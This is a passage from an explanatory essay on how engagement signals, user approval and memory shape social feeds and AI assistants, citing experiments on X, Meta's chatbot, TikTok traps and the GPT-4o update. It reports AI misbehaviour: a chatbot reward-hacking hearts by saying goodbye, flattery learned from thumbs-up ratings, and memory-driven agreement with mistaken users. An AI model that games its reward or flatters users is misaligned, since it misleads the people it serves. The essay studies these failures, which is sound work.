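Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took each person's roughly twenty tweets, scored them 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those chosen by the engagement ranking. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about the same. When asked, people seem to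 prefer politics that agrees with them. The new selection also didn't detectably improve readers' opinions of either side compared with the engagement ranking.

Ranking by stated preferences may not show people more of every kind of group they belong to. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which it reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, compared with ranking by engagement. They also found a partial remedy for politics. When a person had given several tweets the same score, choosing the less hostile ones cut hostility sharply without showing people more of their own side. But this means somebody has to decide to add a value that users hadn't asked for.

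The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and answering detailed questions about twenty tweets is tiring and unlike scrolling. The simulated feed drew on only those twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so it may have had few civil posts from the other side to show. Participants may also have said they disliked angry politics to look good. But they answered privately, about particular tweets, and still approved of plenty of hostility towards their opponents, so this doesn't seem to have been a strong motive.

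### What has changed on X

X has since rebuilt the feed around a model adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI. The new feed still ranks posts by X's predictions of what users will do.

The changes made in 2026 don't all rely on the same signals. In July, X began to give more prominence to replies from people a user already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). In October, Elon Musk described work on predicting how long people will view a post and whether they will finish it (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*). Finishing a long post may be better evidence of interest than an angry reply, but viewing time is also the signal the European Commission wants TikTok to stop using.

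Other changes give users' complaints more weight. Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code with help from Claude, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from 43.2 points to 55.72 between August and December. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies to these posts don't count towards their rank, but Mick could not confirm that this rule is live.

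If it is, a post written to start an argument may do worse now than it would have in 2023. The experiment by Milli and colleagues is therefore good evidence of what engagement ranking can do with one set of weights, but weaker evidence of what X shows people today.

### Training an assistant on hearts

A heart seems a better signal than viewing time, because the user has to hold a finger on a message and choose the heart. Users of Meta's chatbot do this for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on these reactions, then trained versions of the chatbot that gave it different weights while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety the same. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

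| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The first figure is much less certain than the second, since the true increase with the lower weight could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 19%. Helpfulness fell by about 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, and both versions broke safety rules slightly more often than the original.

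The last column shows a reward hack. People often send a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. The chatbot, which was trained to be liked, learned to say goodbye, with sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye repeatedly.

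Defenders could object that the helpfulness score comes from a model trained on the judgements of paid annotators, whom they think companies rely on too much. Perhaps users preferred the warmer chatbot. For some uses they probably did, since the gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the extra hearts are little evidence that the answers had improved. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may also never send a heart, however good the help is, so training everyone's assistant on hearts gives more influence to the people who come to it for company. Approval can mislead training in other ways too, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

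Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with *retention*, meaning that a new user is still active between 8 and 14 days after first trying the chatbot. Users who marked a 10-percentage-point higher share of replies with a heart on their first day had 8% higher odds of being retained, after controlling for how much they used the chatbot that day. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

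This correlation may simply reflect that people who enjoy chatbots both send hearts and come back, in which case getting more hearts from them wouldn't make them more likely to return. Even if hearts did cause retention, the effect would be tiny. The higher weight raised the share of replies with hearts from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 0.028 percentage points. If 10 points raise the odds of retention by 8%, then 0.028 points raise them by about 0.02%. The live test counted hearts but did not measure whether more people came back.

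Retention is also a proxy. The chatbot was trained on predicted hearts, which stood in for retention, which stood in for satisfaction, and even satisfaction may not mean that the chatbot did the user any good. Each step can fail separately. A lonely person might return every day to an assistant that makes it easier to avoid calling a friend, while someone whose tax question got a perfect answer may have no reason to return until next year.

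### Apps that people would pay to remove

Returning to an app seems to be a considered choice. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a visit shows that the person expects to gain something. But people may have a good reason to return to an app they wish didn't exist.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, using real money (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then described a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's, if two-thirds of the university's students signed up. They asked whether respondents would want to be paid for this or would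 pay to make it happen.

| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

By the usual economic measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to these students. Yet on average they would have paid $24 to be rid of it if the others lost it too. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the gap to the harm of being left out. If a student who uses TikTok is $24 worse off than if nobody had it, and quitting alone would make them another $55 worse off, then doing so would leave them $79 worse off in total, so they are better off using the app.

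Even a perfectly rational student with excellent self-control could be caught in the same trap, because nobody can escape it by acting alone. Clicks can't reveal the trap, because each click is a choice about one person's use of the app while everyone else's stays the same. An ordinary A/B test wouldn't reveal it either, because it changes the app for some users but not for their friends.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with map apps and found that students valued them even when everybody's access was at stake. This suggests that the students didn't just dislike technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones. When asked why they stayed on an app they wished didn't exist, 40% of the TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram users gave fear of missing out as the main reason.

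The averages hide a lot of disagreement. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence, so more than half of Instagram's users would have lost something if it had shut down. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In a survey, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60% who would have given up money for a month without it on campus. For Instagram, the survey figure was higher, at 57% compared with 46%. Stated preferences, like revealed ones, are not a single fixed thing. College students may also be unusually easy to trap on an app, because their friends are mostly on the same few.

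The experiment concerns whether an app should exist, not how it ranks posts. It still weakens Zuckerberg's argument in court that people use Instagram more because it is valuable. Many of these students valued access to it only because everyone else had access too.

### Surveys, delayed ratings and user controls

If engagement is a poor guide, a company could ask people what they want. Few users answer surveys, though, which Milli and colleagues give as a reason why feeds still rely mainly on engagement. A company can use the few answers it gets to train a model that predicts what everyone else would have said, as Facebook does with its question about which posts were worth people's time. The prediction is another proxy, built in much the same way as Meta's model of hearts, and a system that optimises it hard enough may find a way to exploit it, as with "bye". It should still be a better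 proxy than viewing time if people answer thoughtfully. Companies can also combine surveys with engagement data, by counting clicks and viewing time only so far as they help to predict what users say they value.

Delayed ratings let people judge content when they are calmer. Someone who loved a video at midnight may think less of it at breakfast. But after two hundred videos they won't remember which ones were worth watching, so delayed ratings are better for judging a whole evening than for ranking individual posts. Some researchers look at when people return instead of asking them, because they think a return visit is more deliberate than a click. That could help detect content that is hard to stop watching, but not the students' trap, because people in the trap keep returning.

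User controls produce less data than viewing time, but a company can give that data a very large weight. According to Mick's reading of the code, X multiplies the predicted probability of "not interested" by −55.72 and the predicted probability of a like by 0.708. A 1% chance of "not interested" therefore lowers a post's score by 0.557 points, and offsetting that would take a 79% chance of a like. Because X predicts the complaint, the penalty also applies to people who never press the button. Twitter's old formula also gave negative feedback a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* supports this because it lets people improve their feeds by saying what they don't want, but says clearer controls would be far better.

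Companies know how much engagement they lose through such changes but have published little about it. Twitter's internal tests imply that people spend less time on the platform when the feed is chronological. Clegg gave a figure for the time Facebook lost through its 2018 changes, but he was an executive defending his employer. Milli and colleagues couldn't measure engagement because they re-ranked tweets that people had already rated, and nobody scrolled through the result.

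In Meta's experiment, choosing the lower weight on hearts over the higher one meant giving up about two-thirds of the extra hearts, but it avoided nearly three-quarters of the loss in helpfulness. That seems like a good trade-off, and Han and colleagues also thought the lower weight struck the healthier balance.

Under the two-selves model, how much a company loses by making its product less moreish may depend on how long it waits to measure the result. In the example above, cutting moreishness from 0.8 to 0.5 shortens each visit by about a fifth and makes it four times as valuable to the user. In a two-week test, this would look like a plain loss. But cutting moreishness from 0.9 to 0.8 brings back a user who had quit, and a company would learn that only by tracking people who leave and don't come back.

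None of these signals would help the students, because no ranking of posts can give them what they want. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend restricting design features that make people afraid of being left out if they don't use an app. Regulators would need to impose those restrictions, because companies gain users from that fear.

### What would settle the question

A large platform could answer much of this with an experiment. It could randomly give some users a feed ranked by engagement and others a feed ranked by predicted survey answers, drawing on all of its posts instead of twenty. After three months, everyone would try the other feed for a few weeks and then choose which to keep. The platform would ask for the choice in the middle of the day and make neither feed the default. It could also offer people money to take the feed they hadn't chosen, to measure how strongly they preferred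 the one they had.

If most people chose the engagement feed, its defenders would have much better evidence than they have now, and it would be hard to argue that people don't really want it. If most people chose the survey feed and then used it less, that would discredit time spent as a measure of value, at least on that platform. A mixed result is more likely, with the engagement feed doing well for cookery and football but badly for politics. The small differences in Milli and colleagues' data already point that way. To study the trap, the platform would have to assign whole campuses or groups of friends to the same feed. An equivalent study of assistants would ask people a month later whether the advice had been any good, and compare their answers with the hearts they gave at the time.

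Some people would choose the survey feed at noon and switch back to the engagement feed at midnight every day, and no experiment can show which of those choices a company should follow. The experiment's three months are also long enough for a feed to change what its users like, so those who chose the engagement feed at the end might have come to prefer it through using it.

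## How learning from feedback changes the system

A feed or an assistant can change a great deal in three months even if its users' tastes stay the same. This system drift can happen in a feed because what it shows affects what it learns next. In an assistant, it can come from training on users' approval or from the notes that many assistants build up about each user.

### Small leads that grow

Suppose a feed covers two topics, gardening and cars, and starts by showing them equally often. Users click on 50% of the gardening videos and 55% of the car videos, and these rates never change. After each round, the feed divides the next round between the topics in proportion to the clicks each received.

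In the first round, cars get 55 clicks for every 50 on gardening, so their share of the feed rises to 52.4%. In the second round, cars have a higher click rate and also more videos, so they collect an even larger share of the clicks. The ratio between the topics grows by the same factor every time:

Cars ÷ gardening after n rounds = 1.1ⁿ

| Rounds | Cars' share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
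| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 25 | 92% |

After 25 rounds, gardening has almost disappeared, yet the company has gained very little, because the share of all videos that users click on has risen only from 52.5% to 54.6%. Users still click on half of the gardening videos they see. But each new round now brings about twelve clicks on cars for each click on gardening, so an engineer looking at the latest figures might conclude that people had lost interest in gardening.

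The feed goes wrong because it counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each topic. If it divided clicks by showings, cars would stay at 52.4%. Real feeds generally predict click rates instead of counting clicks, which avoids this version of the problem. But a feed that always showed the topic with the higher rate would drop gardening after one round, and there would then be no new clicks to show whether interest in it had grown. A company can prevent this by reserving some places for topics the feed would otherwise rarely or never show, though it would lose a few clicks.

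### A campaign against late nights

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that a Chinese short-video platform ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform learned by accident what can happen when a feed suddenly shows people something it had neglected. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the person's feed.

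Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include the many people who never received a reminder. Among those who received one because of the campaign, night use rose by an estimated 93%. After the campaign, total use stayed higher for about six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

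Luo and colleagues think the feed had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it got little data that could correct the estimate. The reminders produced new reactions, and the recommender learned from them. Over the next eight weeks, games had a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the first group than in the second, and books had a 2.4% smaller share. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds generally gained the most. The campaign's ranking change didn't affect live streams, and people didn't watch more of them, so they probably hadn't just grown fonder of the app.

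The random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute, but the explanation for it is less certain. Luo and colleagues inferred what the recommender had learned by examining which videos it showed, and the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share of games. Perhaps the reminders kept some people on the app a little longer, and the recommender learned from whatever they watched next. Under either explanation, a week's campaign would have changed the feed for months.

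If regulators want night-time reminders and a platform delivers them as videos in the feed, people's reactions to them can become training data. The platform could exclude those reactions from training or show the reminders outside the feed.

### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots have been learning bad behavior from the public for at least a decade. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. Many of those users were trying to make Tay misbehave, whereas the sycophancy in OpenAI's ChatGPT in April 2025 came partly from people pressing thumbs-up on replies they liked.

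While preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI's engineers made many versions and tested the best few on users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one version, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

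OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh its team's impressions against good metrics. It relied on the metrics and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April.

Users complained immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Fortune described a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT responded with enthusiastic encouragement. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

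OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each reply's total depends on the weight given to the thumbs reward, with the remaining weight going to the main reward.

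| Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two engineers each test a change that raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.3, both will find that training still favours honesty. But if the company then makes both changes, training will favour flattery.

The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they also measured what users liked. If flattery earns approval during training, it will probably earn approval in a test. The tone team's unease was valuable because it didn't depend on users' approval.

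The rollback didn't end the flattery. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases alone how much training on users' approval contributed.

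### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, take testers' impressions more seriously, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

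OpenAI introduced sycophancy tests. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages, where a lower score is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

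These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a sycophancy score is another proxy. A model could learn to drop the gushing phrases the scorer detects and still tell people what they want to hear. But outside evaluators from Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

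The figures don't measure how much weight OpenAI now gives to users' approval, and the company still has a commercial reason to seek that approval. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still using it every day, and some protested that its successor was cold. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* described OpenAI as still trying to get ChatGPT to disagree with users when it should.

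### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people generally prefer replies that agree with them. This is a weaker claim than the one the GPT-4o incident might suggest, that training on approval will always produce a flatterer. Using three large collections of human choices between replies, they calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's collection, 8.6 in public votes on the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

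In many cases people preferred agreement because the user was right. The collections differed most when the user was wrong. When the user made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships, people on Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The result depends partly on who is judging and what the company asks them to judge.

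This gives some support to defenders of learning from users, since a company could collect feedback that doesn't reward flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these collections, and training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. A *Wall Street Journal* article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on the company's tests of science and reasoning.

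Companies can't avoid the problem by replacing users with AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one model write scoring rules for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness. Its rule for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each rule. On average, these models agreed when they shouldn't have 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. When values were picked at random, some increased this kind of agreement and others reduced it.

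### Assistants that remember

Memory can make an assistant more agreeable without any training. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models either the students' conversations or short memory profiles based on them, and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from Reddit posts, and other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

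| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with memory profile | Change with conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain why a short profile often had more effect than two weeks of conversation. The length of the context also affected some models. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic when given conversations unrelated to the user.

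Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found a smaller average effect. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the user. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

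Some of the largest effects come from questions designed to elicit agreement with a mistake. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asks questions containing factual mistakes related to a user's profile and scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they avoid agreeing. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89. With each of four memory systems, GPT-4o-mini scored 38–44 and Gemini scored 56–62. The memory systems often retrieved notes unrelated to the question, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question itself.

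Giving a model personal information about a user can also make its advice more independent. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with descriptions of invented users. The models generally became more emotionally validating, but when users asked for personal advice, they also became more likely to question how the user had framed the problem, often by pointing to the user's traits. In debates, however, they became more open to the user's position.

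When an agent writes its own notes, one mistaken note can affect many later tasks. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who insists that throwing things away is never right and calls the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

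Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it hadn't. Part of this gap may exist because agents saved the claims they were already more likely to rely on. In 38.8% of runs, the agent also recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

Newer models failed much less often. GPT-6-Sol failed in about 15% of runs with one agent program and 13% with another, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. In a test of remedies on another model, editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, and a firm instruction not to save such claims removed the extra failures.

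### Drift for one user and drift for everyone

The decluttering note affects one user and that user's clients, while the GPT-4o update changed the replies that hundreds of millions of people received.

Drift that affects every user is easier to notice because people can compare screenshots, as they did that weekend. If memory makes an assistant flatter one person, nobody else sees the same replies, and that person may never see what the assistant would have said without the memory. The company might miss it too, because if memory makes an assistant more agreeable to half its users and more independent with the other half, the average won't change.

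One kind of drift can also lead to the other. If memory makes an assistant flatter a user and the user responds with a thumbs-up, the company may train the next version on that rating. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. On a feed, a single reaction can contribute to both kinds of drift.

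An assistant can drift for all its users even if its models stay frozen. GPT-5 launched with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons longer. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models. If users switched away from the slower model, the router could learn to send more questions to the fast one, changing ChatGPT's answers without a change to either model.

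### When drift is an improvement

A feed can learn a new slang word or adjust to the start of a football tournament without anyone at the company deciding that it should, and most users would be annoyed if it didn't. Drift also lets a system correct its makers' wrong guesses. Cursor's engineers hope for this when they train on programmers' reactions, though their system's two reward hacks were also drift.

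The sleep campaign is a harder case. After it, people were more likely to watch what the feed recommended in almost every category, so the recommender seems to have become better at choosing videos for them. Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting a mistaken belief about users. The platform had told people to go to bed, though, and they stayed up later. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone was happier or more tired, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new feed was better for its users.

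Drift is an improvement if it brings a system closer to something people want, judged by more than the signal that caused it. If a coding assistant learns from accepted suggestions, good evidence of improvement would be that its programs then pass more tests, not just that users accept more suggestions. Someone who objects to hidden influence might still complain that nobody told users about the change. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

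### Who answers for a change nobody chose?

ChatGPT praised the idea of a soggy cereal cafe, though no one at OpenAI had decided that it should. Engineers chose the reward signals, and users rated replies one at a time. A user who pressed thumbs-up on a kind answer wasn't asking for ChatGPT to flatter strangers, and had no way of knowing how OpenAI would use the rating.

Most of the responsibility still belongs to OpenAI, which decided what to reward, how much, and when to release the result. An owner who gives a dog a treat whenever it barks is responsible for the barking, even if she didn't mean to encourage it. OpenAI accepted responsibility, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

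Blame also depends on what a company could have foreseen. A researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compares OpenAI's safety promises with its admission that it hadn't tested for sycophancy, and concludes that the release was premature. The platform that ran the sleep campaign has a better excuse, since few people would have predicted that asking users to go to bed would keep them up.

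That excuse no longer holds once the company knows what is happening. If it had left the feed as it was after seeing eight weeks of higher night use, it would have been making a choice. OpenAI also made a choice when it kept GG for its other strengths, because Altman had already complained about recent versions.

When a company divides work among teams, it can end up with no one responsible for the whole. Different people tested the parts of OpenAI's April update separately, and the team that disliked the result couldn't stop it. OpenAI has promised to let personality problems block a release, which would fix this if someone has the authority to block one even when the A/B results are good.

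Responsibility for bad advice is divided differently when an agent learns through memory. A user who insists that an agent remember a bad rule is partly to blame for the bad advice that follows. The user is less to blame if the agent turned a passing remark into a firm preference, and the client with the decluttering guide isn't to blame at all.

### Telling learning from deterioration

A company needs evidence from outside the training signal to tell whether a system has learned or got worse. If the system is an assistant, the company can ask every version the same questions. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.1 Instant and found that it performed slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on mental health and emotional reliance. A similar test for flattery in April 2025 would have given the tone team a score to weigh against the A/B results.

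Testing memory requires a different comparison, in which the same model answers the same question with and without its notes about the user. It is useful if the notes lead the assistant to leave nuts out of a recipe, but they shouldn't change its answer to whether a business plan's sums are right. A company can test a feed by showing a few videos at random. In the example with two topics, this would show that people still click on half of the gardening videos after 25 rounds.

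Some changes appear only over time, so a company can also keep a small random group of users on an old version for several months. A one-week test of the sleep campaign would have shown the rise in night use but not that it lasted. The comparison is imperfect because a recommender that learns from one group may also change what it shows the other. Luo and colleagues think this made their estimates too low.

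Fixed tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI had tests for maths, coding and safety, and the results generally looked good. Once a company trains on a score, as OpenAI did with a score for sycophancy, it needs a separate measure to check the result, preferably one designed by people who aren't doing the training.

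## Do these systems change what their users want and believe?

Suppose a feed's predictions of whether a man will finish a video are right 60% of the time in January and 75% of the time by December. The feed may have learned that he likes cycling. He may have taken up cycling during the year, perhaps because of the feed. Or he may have got into the habit of letting whichever video comes first play to the end, which makes him easy to predict whatever he likes. Ashton and Franklin warn that the company may not know which of these has happened, because its logs show better predictions in every case.

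### Telling learning from influence

To check whether its system is changing a user, a company could start by running the model it had in January on his behaviour in December. If that model predicts him better than it did in January, he has become easier to predict, because the model hasn't been updated since. This wouldn't show what changed him. He may have bought a bicycle because his office moved, for example, rather than because of anything the system showed him.

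To find out whether a feed changed what people want or believe, researchers need to assign people to different systems at random. They also need to ask people about their wants or beliefs, or observe their choices outside the system, because clicks within it may change only because the system offers different things.

### Different clicks, same opinions

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 American participants. In the first three, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. Some got balanced menus, with two videos on each side of the issue, while others got slanted menus, with three videos that agreed with the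 one they had just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

Slanted menus changed what people watched. Among liberals, the share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points, and among conservatives it fell by 12. But someone choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the menu had more videos from one side. A company that saw only the clicks might conclude that its conservative users had become more conservative.

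Almost all the effects on participants' stated opinions were too small to detect, and the largest clear one was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by showing some participants increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had learned something new, but the increasing extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

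Twenty-three minutes is long for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of similar experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But a regular YouTube user may watch for more than 23 minutes on the first evening. The recommendations also weren't based on people's viewing histories, so the experiment tested slanted recommendations rather than personalized ones.

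In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking that learned from its users. They showed lists of news articles to hundreds of people in turn. Each person clicked on an article and could then highlight it, which stood in for liking or sharing. Clicks and highlights moved articles up the list that later participants saw.

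In the strongest version of their ranking rule, an ordinary click adds 1 point to an article's popularity and a highlighted click adds 101. Suppose a moderate article gets 50 clicks and no highlights, while an extreme one gets five clicks, one of them highlighted. The moderate article scores 50 and the extreme one 105. People with extreme views highlight more often, so the articles they like rise to the top, where more moderate readers click on them.

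When the researchers combined a strong reward for highlights with separate rankings for left, centre and right, people read more extreme and more polarised news than under a neutral ranking. The experiment doesn't show which of the two changes mattered more, because participants got both or neither. It also measured clicks, not opinions. In the underlying model, reading becomes more extreme even though nobody's tastes change. The same trend in a real feed's logs would therefore be poor evidence that the feed had radicalised anyone.

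### Switching an algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less abusive language and more posts from moderate friends.

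The researchers found no significant change in participants' political knowledge, views on issues or *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. There is a separate dispute over changes Meta made to its ordinary algorithm during the study.

The experiment tested what happened when people who had already been using the ranked feed stopped using it. Any effect the feed had already had on their politics could have persisted after they stopped, so the result doesn't mean that feed algorithms have little political effect, though many people took it as evidence of that.

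### Switching an algorithm on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one, and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The table compares, in percentage points, people who had to switch with similar people who kept their original feed.

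| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. On a combined measure of political attitudes, switching the ranked feed on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift that seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

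The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and people new to it began to follow conservative activists. Someone who follows an account still sees its posts after switching to a chronological feed. The researchers found that the newcomers' chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

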